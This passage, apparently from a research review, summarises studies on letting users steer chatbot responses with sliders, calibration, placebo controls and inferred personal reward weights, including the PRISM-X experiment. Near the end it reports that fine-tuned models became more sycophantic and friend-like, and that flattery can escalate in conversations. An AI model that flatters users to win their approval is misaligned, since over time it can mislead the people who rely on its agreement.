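The users' wording was often adequate. In 54% of cases, raters thought a user's first prompt described the target better than it described the image the model made from it. In such cases, the model would still have produced a poor match for a more articulate user.

In a smaller experiment with text, 62 people tried to get one of five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to turn an ordinary news headline into a target version with a particular style. Raters were very satisfied with fewer than a fifth of the results, and the last attempt was closer to the target than the first only 47% of the time. The task was artificially hard because people could not use any word from the target unless it was also in the original headline. Someone who wants a livelier headline would also accept many versions. The results are therefore better evidence that rewording a request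 often fails to help than that users rarely get an acceptable headline.

Vafa and colleagues then let people choose between images instead of rewriting the prompt. After an initial prompt, the program showed two variations of the current image, and the user picked one or kept the current one. This experiment had 500 participants and used Stable Diffusion 1.4, an older image generator. The table shows how often the last image was closer to the target than the first.

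| Method | Varied images | Abstract tile patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the prompt | 55% | 56% |
| Choosing among random variations | 62% | 67% |
| Choosing among variations a trained program selected | 74% | 71% |

The trained program also improved images more than twice as much, on average, as rewriting did. Part of the advantage probably comes from being able to keep the current image, which protects users from ending on a bad attempt. Users who rewrote their prompts were scored on their last image, even if an earlier one was better. Choosing also suits images because people can compare them at a glance, whereas two versions of a long answer take time to read.

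### Sliders that users tried

Sliders have had only small public trials. Three studies from 2026, with 42 participants in total, compared them with prompting. No company appears to have published a trial of the sliders or presets in its own chat product.

The widget study by Zhang and colleagues also gave users a known target. Its system turns a phrase in the prompt, such as "funny", into a slider. Before generating each word, it compares the model's next-word probabilities with and without the phrase, and multiplies the difference between their logarithms by the slider's setting, which runs from 0 to 3. At 0 the phrase has no effect, at 1 it has its usual effect, and at 3 its effect is exaggerated. In a technical test, each step on a seven-step scale raised the judged strength of an attribute by 0.61 steps on average, compared with 0.32 when the level was written into the prompt, as in "formality: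 2/7".

Twelve people used this system and ordinary prompting to match target versions of an email or an explanation. Raters who didn't know which method had produced a text counted how many of four criteria it met. The average was 3.61 with the widgets and 3.31 with prompting. Sliders accounted for 86% of changes to the widgets, and people used them mostly for tone. To explain the appeal, one participant described a prompt that was meant to halve a text but cut it to a fifth. Another first moved sliders to the maximum to find out what the middle settings meant. For simple tasks, eight of the twelve preferred ordinary prompting.

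The gain may not have come from the sliders. The system also suggested preferences, highlighted the words each control had affected and kept a map of earlier versions, all of which would help someone match a target.

Bo, Passarella-Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Chatbots*, tested sliders based on steering vectors, which shift a model's internal activations. They first tested the vectors on five open models with 1.6 to 9 billion parameters, using 30 real requests for things like travel plans and gift ideas. The vectors covered five preferences, such as budget or luxury. The researchers measured the effect by calculating whether each response was more similar to Yelp reviews of cheap businesses or expensive ones. In all five models, responses moved further in the requested direction as the steering strength rose, but their quality dropped when the strength was outside a limited range.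 Written preferences could add to a vector's effect or work against it. For cost, written preferences had a statistically clear effect only on Gemma 2 9B, so the researchers chose that model for their user study.

Fourteen people then planned gifts, a holiday, a restaurant visit and a week's meals. Each person used four versions of the chatbot, one per task:

- a slider from −100 to 100, which users could move at any time
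- a calibration step, in which users compared pairs of responses two or three times before the conversation
- background learning, which changed the strength when a user's messages expressed dissatisfaction
- prompting alone

Participants rated their own preferences from 1 to 10 before starting. The table shows how closely the chatbot's responses followed those ratings, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relation. It also shows how many people said they were most likely to use each version again.

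| Version | Correlation with the user's own rating | Favourite of |
|---|---|---|
| Slider | 0.46 | 6 |
| Calibration | 0.59 | 3 |
| Background learning | 0.26 | 5 |
| Prompting alone | 0.11 | 0 |

These figures favour the slider and calibration, but the evidence has two weaknesses. The reported significance levels make sense only if each response counts as a separate observation. Several responses to the same person are not independent, so the results are less certain than the paper suggests. Success was also judged against a rating on a scale, which resembles a slider setting. Someone who has just rated their taste for luxury at 3 out of 10 can set the slider to match without learning whether they like the restaurants it produces.

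Responses matched users' ratings best in the calibration version, yet they had almost no correlation (0.04) with the steering strength that calibration had chosen. One participant wanted luxury, but their calibration ended at 75% budget, and they then typed requests for designer options. The match may therefore come more from what people wrote than from the calibration.

Average ratings of satisfaction, perceived control and likelihood of using the chatbot again did not differ reliably between prompting and any other version, though with 14 participants, the study could have detected only a large difference. All three steered versions gave people more confidence that the chatbot would remember their preferences. Opinions about the versions differed widely. One participant compared calibration to an eye test, where choosing between A and B gradually narrows down the prescription. Some liked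 having the chatbot learn in the background, while another felt judged by it.

Bo and colleagues acknowledge that prompting alone was a weak baseline because they gave users no help with writing prompts and used a small model, Gemma 2 9B. It follows instructions less well than the models in commercial products, so someone using a current ChatGPT or Claude model would need a slider less to get recommendations for cheap restaurants.

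To choose which sliders to offer, *DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) generates 30 drafts for a prompt, finds the main ways in which the drafts' activations differ, and has a language model name each difference. A request for an urgent workplace message produced sliders for urgency, formality and directness. Sixteen people revised five drafts with the sliders and five by prompting, using the same 4-billion-parameter model for both.

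| Measure | Prompting | Sliders |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per draft | 5.7 minutes | 3.2 minutes |
| Median effort, out of 7 | 6 | 2 |
| Median success by the user's own rating, out of 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Felt more in control | 7 people | 9 people |
| Would rather use for their own writing | 8 people | 8 people |

The sliders saved time and effort without making people feel more successful. All 16 participants said the sliders covered things they wanted to adjust, and 15 said they would not have thought to ask for the same changes. The same omission weakened the written instructions about lotteries. However, people may come to want a change because they see a slider for it, and nobody independently rated the finished texts. Participants also gave the sliders a lukewarm median rating of 4.5 out of 7 for changing only what their labels described. Several asked for sliders and prompting together,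 which the full system offers but the experiment discouraged.

### Controls that do nothing

People can like having a control even if it does nothing. *The Illusion of Control* (2018) describes two studies of settings for social media feeds, one based on interviews and one online. People were more satisfied with their feed when it had controls, whether or not the controls worked. When a feed didn't match their expectations, they often blamed themselves. Expectations alone can have a similar effect. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) cites an earlier experiment in which players found a game more immersive after being given a false description of its system.

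*Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (2026) predicts that people who choose a model labelled as weaker but more energy-efficient will be less satisfied, even if the technology is identical. If so, calling a setting "low effort" could make its answers seem worse than they are.

A placebo effect is more plausible for some chat settings than for others. Users of a feed can't see what it would have contained at another setting. Similarly, a user who sets warmth to "More" in ChatGPT never sees the answer the other setting would have given, and the change is modest. A broken length slider would be easier to notice, and a broken emoji setting easier still.

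None of the three slider studies included a slider that did nothing, so their ratings can't distinguish the effect of steering from that of simply having a control. In the widget study, the average sense of control rose from 4.1 to 6.3 out of 7, while the number of criteria met rose by only 0.3 out of 4. Some of that gap could be a placebo effect, although people may also have valued seeing what each control did. The steerable chatbots did not reliably raise satisfaction or perceived control, so adding a slider doesn't guarantee a placebo effect.

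Real personalisation can also fail to improve ratings. *Tailored to you* (2026) followed people over several sessions with a chatbot that personalised its responses using a survey, using memory, or not at all. Neither kind of personalisation made a detectable difference to how appropriate or competent people found the chatbot. Ratings of competence rose over time in all three groups, so a company that personalised everyone's chatbot and compared ratings before and after could have wrongly credited personalisation with the increase.

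## Inferring a user's weights from past choices

When a user picks one response over another, the choice is evidence of which attributes they value. A system can estimate the user's weights from such choices, so the user never has to state a priority or set a slider. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) argue for this in *LoRe*, saying that people find their preferences hard to put into words and so struggle to specify weights.

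Training a separate reward model for each person would typically take thousands of comparisons per person. A factorised reward needs far fewer because users share most of it:

user's score for a response = weight₁ × basis score₁ + weight₂ × basis score₂ + …

This is a weighted sum with the limits described earlier, but nobody has to name the attributes in advance. A network produces the basis scores, and training adjusts the network until some weighted sum of those scores explains each person's choices. All users share the same bases but have different weights. The idea comes from recommender systems, which use a few of a person's ratings and the patterns in everyone else's to predict whether that person will like a film.

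### How each choice shifts the estimate

Suppose there are two bases, which happen to measure brevity and detail, and a user's weights on them sum to one. A short answer scores 3 points higher than a long one on brevity and 3 points lower on detail. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the user picks the short answer 14% of the time if their weight on brevity is 0.2, 50% if it is 0.5, and 86% if it is 0.8.

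Data from other users supplies a starting guess, called a prior. Suppose 50% of users have a weight of 0.2, 30% have 0.5 and 20% have 0.8. After each choice, Bayes' rule multiplies each share by the probability that such a user would have made that choice, then rescales the shares to sum to one.

| Choices so far | Average estimate of the weight on brevity | Best fit without a prior |
|---|---|---|
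| None | 0.41 | None |
| Short | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Short, short | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Short, short, long | 0.55 | 0.62 |

Without a prior, a single choice of a shorter response would lead to an estimate that the user cares only about brevity, because that weighting makes the choice most likely. The prior keeps the estimate close to the weights common among other users until there is enough evidence to move it.

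Some comparisons give no information about a user's weights. If one answer were 2 points ahead on both bases, for example, a user would pick it 88% of the time whatever their weights. The short and long answers are informative because users with different weights would choose differently. A system can therefore look for the pair where the weights that are still plausible predict the most different choices.

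*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings et al., 2025) does this by generating pairs of responses for the purpose. Fifteen comparisons chosen this way were as useful as more than 40 random ones. An earlier method, tested in a simulated robot task, halved the number of questions needed. Both results come from simulated users, and real people may answer difficult questions less consistently.

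### From hidden variables to written profiles

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) introduced the earlier method, variational preference learning, in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*. An encoder network takes several of a user's past comparisons and summarises the user as a list of hidden numbers, each with an average and a spread. The reward model then uses these numbers as input along with the response.

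With Llama 2 7B, this predicted 76% of choices, compared with 47% for an ordinary reward model. But the researchers had constructed two types of user, one that always preferred the more helpful response and one that preferred the more honest. They had also removed the pairs on which both types agreed, so no single score could do much better than guessing on the rest. With four types and a smaller model, the figures were 61% and 53%.

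Shenfeld and colleagues used a factorised reward instead. They arranged choices in a grid, with a row for each user and a column for each pair of responses, and looked for a few patterns, or bases, that could reproduce the grid. This requires many users to judge the same pairs, which is rare in existing datasets. PRISM's participants, for example, wrote their own prompts, so the researchers had language models supply the missing judgements. Using more than six bases added little on that data.

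In another test, 28 volunteers each made 15 comparisons to teach the system their weights and 15 more to test it. They preferred the personalised responses to GPT-4o's ordinary ones 67% of the time, with a margin of error of about 10 points. The test did not include responses tuned to the average volunteer, so some of the gain may have come from changes that nearly everyone liked.

*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches in a method called VRF. VRF again represents each user as an average and a spread, and it sets the user's weights by how close the user lies to each of several shared bases. Choices count for more when the encoder's estimate of them is less uncertain, and the spread narrows as choices accumulate. During training, a comparison counts for less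 when the bases that matter to the user give conflicting results for it.

The table shows how often several methods predicted which of two responses a user preferred, averaged over users in the training data and new ones. All used a model with 0.6 billion parameters.

| Reward model | Simulated users with very different tastes | PRISM participants |
|---|---|---|
| One for everybody | 90.4% | 60.1% |
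| Variational preference learning | 86.6% | 59.2% |
| LoRe | 89.0% | 60.0% |
| VRF | 95.3% | 61.8% |

VRF beat the shared model by 4.9 points on simulated users but by only 1.7 on real people. The two older methods did no better than the shared model on either group. VRF was also better calibrated. On PRISM, its predicted probabilities differed from the actual results by an average of 2.7 percentage points, compared with 8.4 for the shared model.

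A wide spread can reflect either too little data or varied preferences. One PRISM participant had a wide spread because there were only three comparisons to learn from, so more data would help. Another had one because their ten comparisons pointed to five different styles. This participant may want different things from different requests, in which case no single set of weights is right.

*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by having a language model write a new profile for each request. The model reads some of the user's past choices and the current prompt, describes what the user probably wants in this case, and turns that description into a weighted rubric. This method predicted 65.3% of choices on PRISM and 72.7% of Arena votes, compared with 63.3% and 67.2% for a shared reward model of the same size. An earlier method, *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts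 for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025), writes one fixed profile per user and scored 62.8% on PRISM in the same tests.

Averaging the scores from 16 drafts of the user's profile and the profiles of 8 similar users raised accuracy further, to 68.1% on PRISM and 75.9% on Arena. Using only the similar users' profiles lowered it to 57.7% on PRISM, worse than the shared model, so other people's data can't replace the user's own choices. Both datasets had been filtered to keep users whose choices looked highly personal, so the gain for a typical user is probably smaller.

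### PRISM-X

A system that can predict a user's recorded choices must still produce responses that the user prefers. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PRISM-X* by inviting PRISM participants back after two years. In September 2025, 530 people from 52 countries talked to four models without knowing which was which.

The base model was Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers used DPO to fine-tune one copy on the pooled PRISM choices of all participants. They trained a second copy on the same choices but also gave each person their own weights on a shared set of learned components. The weighted blend of components enters the model as ten artificial tokens before the prompt, so the method resembles a factorised reward built into the language model itself. The fourth model received a written description of the person in its prompt. This description gave demographic details and, for some participants,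 a GPT-4o summary of their earlier conversations and choices. The fourth model had 8 or 70 billion parameters, depending on the participant.

Each person held conversations on a topic of their choice, their values, a controversial subject and their emotional wellbeing. They wrote an opening prompt, picked the best of the four models' responses, and talked to all four for at least two minutes. They then ranked the models and rated them from 0 to 100.

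| Model | Picked as best opening response | Rating compared with the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, with individual weights | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Fine-tuned on pooled choices | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Base model | 22.0% | – |
| Description in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Most of the improvement came from the pooled choices. Individual weights added about 1.5 points to the rating and 10 cents to the weekly price that people said they would pay. The differences in price and opening choices were not statistically reliable after correction for multiple tests, and the final rankings showed no clear difference between the two fine-tuned models.

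Length explains part of these results. The fine-tuned models' opening responses averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the base model and 262 for the prompted one. Each additional 100 characters multiplied a response's odds of being picked by 1.57. After adjusting for length, the model with individual weights still beat the base model, while the pooled model's advantage shrank more. The prompted model's disadvantage in choices and rankings was no longer statistically clear.

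The low score for prompting is weak evidence against written profiles, because Kirk and colleagues used small open models and did not optimise the prompts. They expect prompting to work better in leading models.

The small benefit of individual weights may be due to outdated preferences. When shown what they had written in 2023 about how a model should behave, 92% of participants agreed that it still reflected their preferences. That suggests stability, but people readily accept statements presented as their own, as the choice blindness experiment showed. Their tastes in actual responses may also have changed more than their stated preferences.

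### Real and simulated users

Kirk and colleagues then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant, based on that person's demographic details and own descriptions of their values and wishes. In one version, GPT-4o held its own conversations with the four models. In the other, it read the participant's real conversations and ranked the models based on those.

Both versions roughly recovered the overall popularity of the models. But the version given real conversations ranked the pooled model above the one with individual weights, reversing the comparison that matters most for personalisation.

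Agreement with individual people was much weaker. The simulator identified the participant's favourite model 40% of the time after reading their conversations and 32% of the time after having its own conversations, compared with 25% for guessing. For comparison, participants ranked their highest-rated model first 69% of the time.

The simulator also had biases that people did not share. When it held its own conversations, it ranked the model listed first as best 45% of the time and the model listed last as best 7% of the time. Real participants did so 24% and 29% of the time, respectively. Simulated users wrote in a polished style, flattered the models and kept to familiar policy debates such as universal basic income, while real participants also raised subjects such as abortion and immigration.

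These differences changed how the tested models behaved. In real conversations, flattery from one side tended to make the other side's next message more flattering, but when a simulated user became more flattering, the model became less so. A developer who tested only on simulated users could therefore miss flattery that grows over a real conversation. GPT-4o is an old model, and researchers have since trained specialised simulators, so these results do not show the best that simulation can do.

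### Why the predicted gains were larger

The gain in PRISM-X looks small beside the one Fradkin and colleagues predicted from Arena votes. In their simulation, a router given each user's tastes beat one given only the average user's 62% of the time. The closest comparison in PRISM-X is between individual weights and pooled training. The odds from the opening choices imply that people would pick the response from the model with individual weights about 53% of the time.

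One reason is that the Arena figure is a prediction for simulated users whose tastes never change, while real people are less consistent.

The histories also differ. In the Arena simulation, it took 40 comparisons, each with a new prompt, to close 58% of the gap between knowing only the prompt and knowing the user. PRISM participants had each given about 46 ratings, but these came from only five or six conversations. PRISM's 50-word limit also left little room for tables and links, two of the features on which Arena users disagree most. Participants' own comments improved predictions by only 0.13 points, which also suggests that the PRISM data reveal less about individual preferences.

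Another difference is that the router picks from ten finished responses, each by a different model, while a fine-tuned model writes only one. When Fradkin and colleagues used 40 past choices to assign each simulated user one model in advance, the assigned model beat the best model for the average user only 53% of the time. The PRISM-X figure is also 53%, but the baselines differ and the exact match is probably a coincidence.

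Pooled training may also personalise answers to some extent. People who ask similar questions often want similar answers, so a model trained on everyone's choices can learn to adjust its style to the prompt. Kirk and colleagues suggest that this left less for individual weights to add.

*Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) ranked models separately for each of 115 active Arena users and found an average correlation of only 0.04 with the overall ranking. If this reflects real differences in taste, it would support the larger estimate, and choosing a model for each user would be very valuable. But one person's votes may be too few to rank many models reliably, and random error would also push the correlation towards zero.

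### What users lose when the weights are hidden

Inferred weights are harder for a user to check than a custom instruction, which the user can read and delete. This is true even if a company displays the weights, because different bases can give identical predictions. Suppose someone's weights are 0.6 on brevity and 0.4 on warmth. Every response gets the same score if the bases are changed to "brevity plus warmth", with a weight of 0.5, and "brevity minus warmth", with a weight of 0.1. The second description is correct but hardly useful to someone who wants warmer answers.

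To name their bases, Shenfeld and colleagues showed GPT-4 the responses that scored highest and lowest on each one. It produced labels such as "Informal vs. Formal", which a settings page could show. But the bases were learned from simulated users whose tastes were built from attributes like these, so bases learned from real people may be harder to name.

P-GenRM's profiles are in plain language, so a user could spot a mistake in one. But the system writes a new profile for each request and may average many drafts. Correcting one profile might not change the next unless the company saved the correction as a standing instruction.

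People seem to care how a system learns about them. Participants in PRISM-X rated six ways of personalising a model for usefulness, comfort and their sense of autonomy. Methods that rely on what users deliberately tell the system, such as stated preferences and ratings of responses, averaged 74 out of 100, while methods that infer preferences without asking averaged 53. Using chat history scored in between, because people found it useful but felt it reduced their autonomy. Many people may therefore accept a system that learns their weights from comparisons they make for that purpose, even if they would object to one that learns them from everything they type.

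Inference can also make a temporary preference last. Someone going through a bad month may keep choosing comforting answers, so the system raises their weight on warmth and shows them warmer answers. If both options in every later comparison are equally warm, the user's choices can't lower that weight. Occasionally showing a contrasting response would prevent this. In the simulation by Fradkin and colleagues, every comparison paired the best guess for the user with a response from a randomly chosen model. Making older choices count for less would also help, but VRF doesn't do this, and Lee and colleagues leave changing preferences to future work.

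Some of the habits that training reinforces may be bad for users. In PRISM-X, both fine-tuned models were more sycophantic than the other two and more inclined to act like a friend. Among responses of equal length, people rated those with more of either trait higher. Kirk and colleagues did not measure the long-term effects, but warn that in a short test people may reward a trait that harms them over months of use. A user whose choices made a model more agreeable might take its agreement as a sign that they were right, whereas one who wrote "agree with me more" would know they had asked for it.
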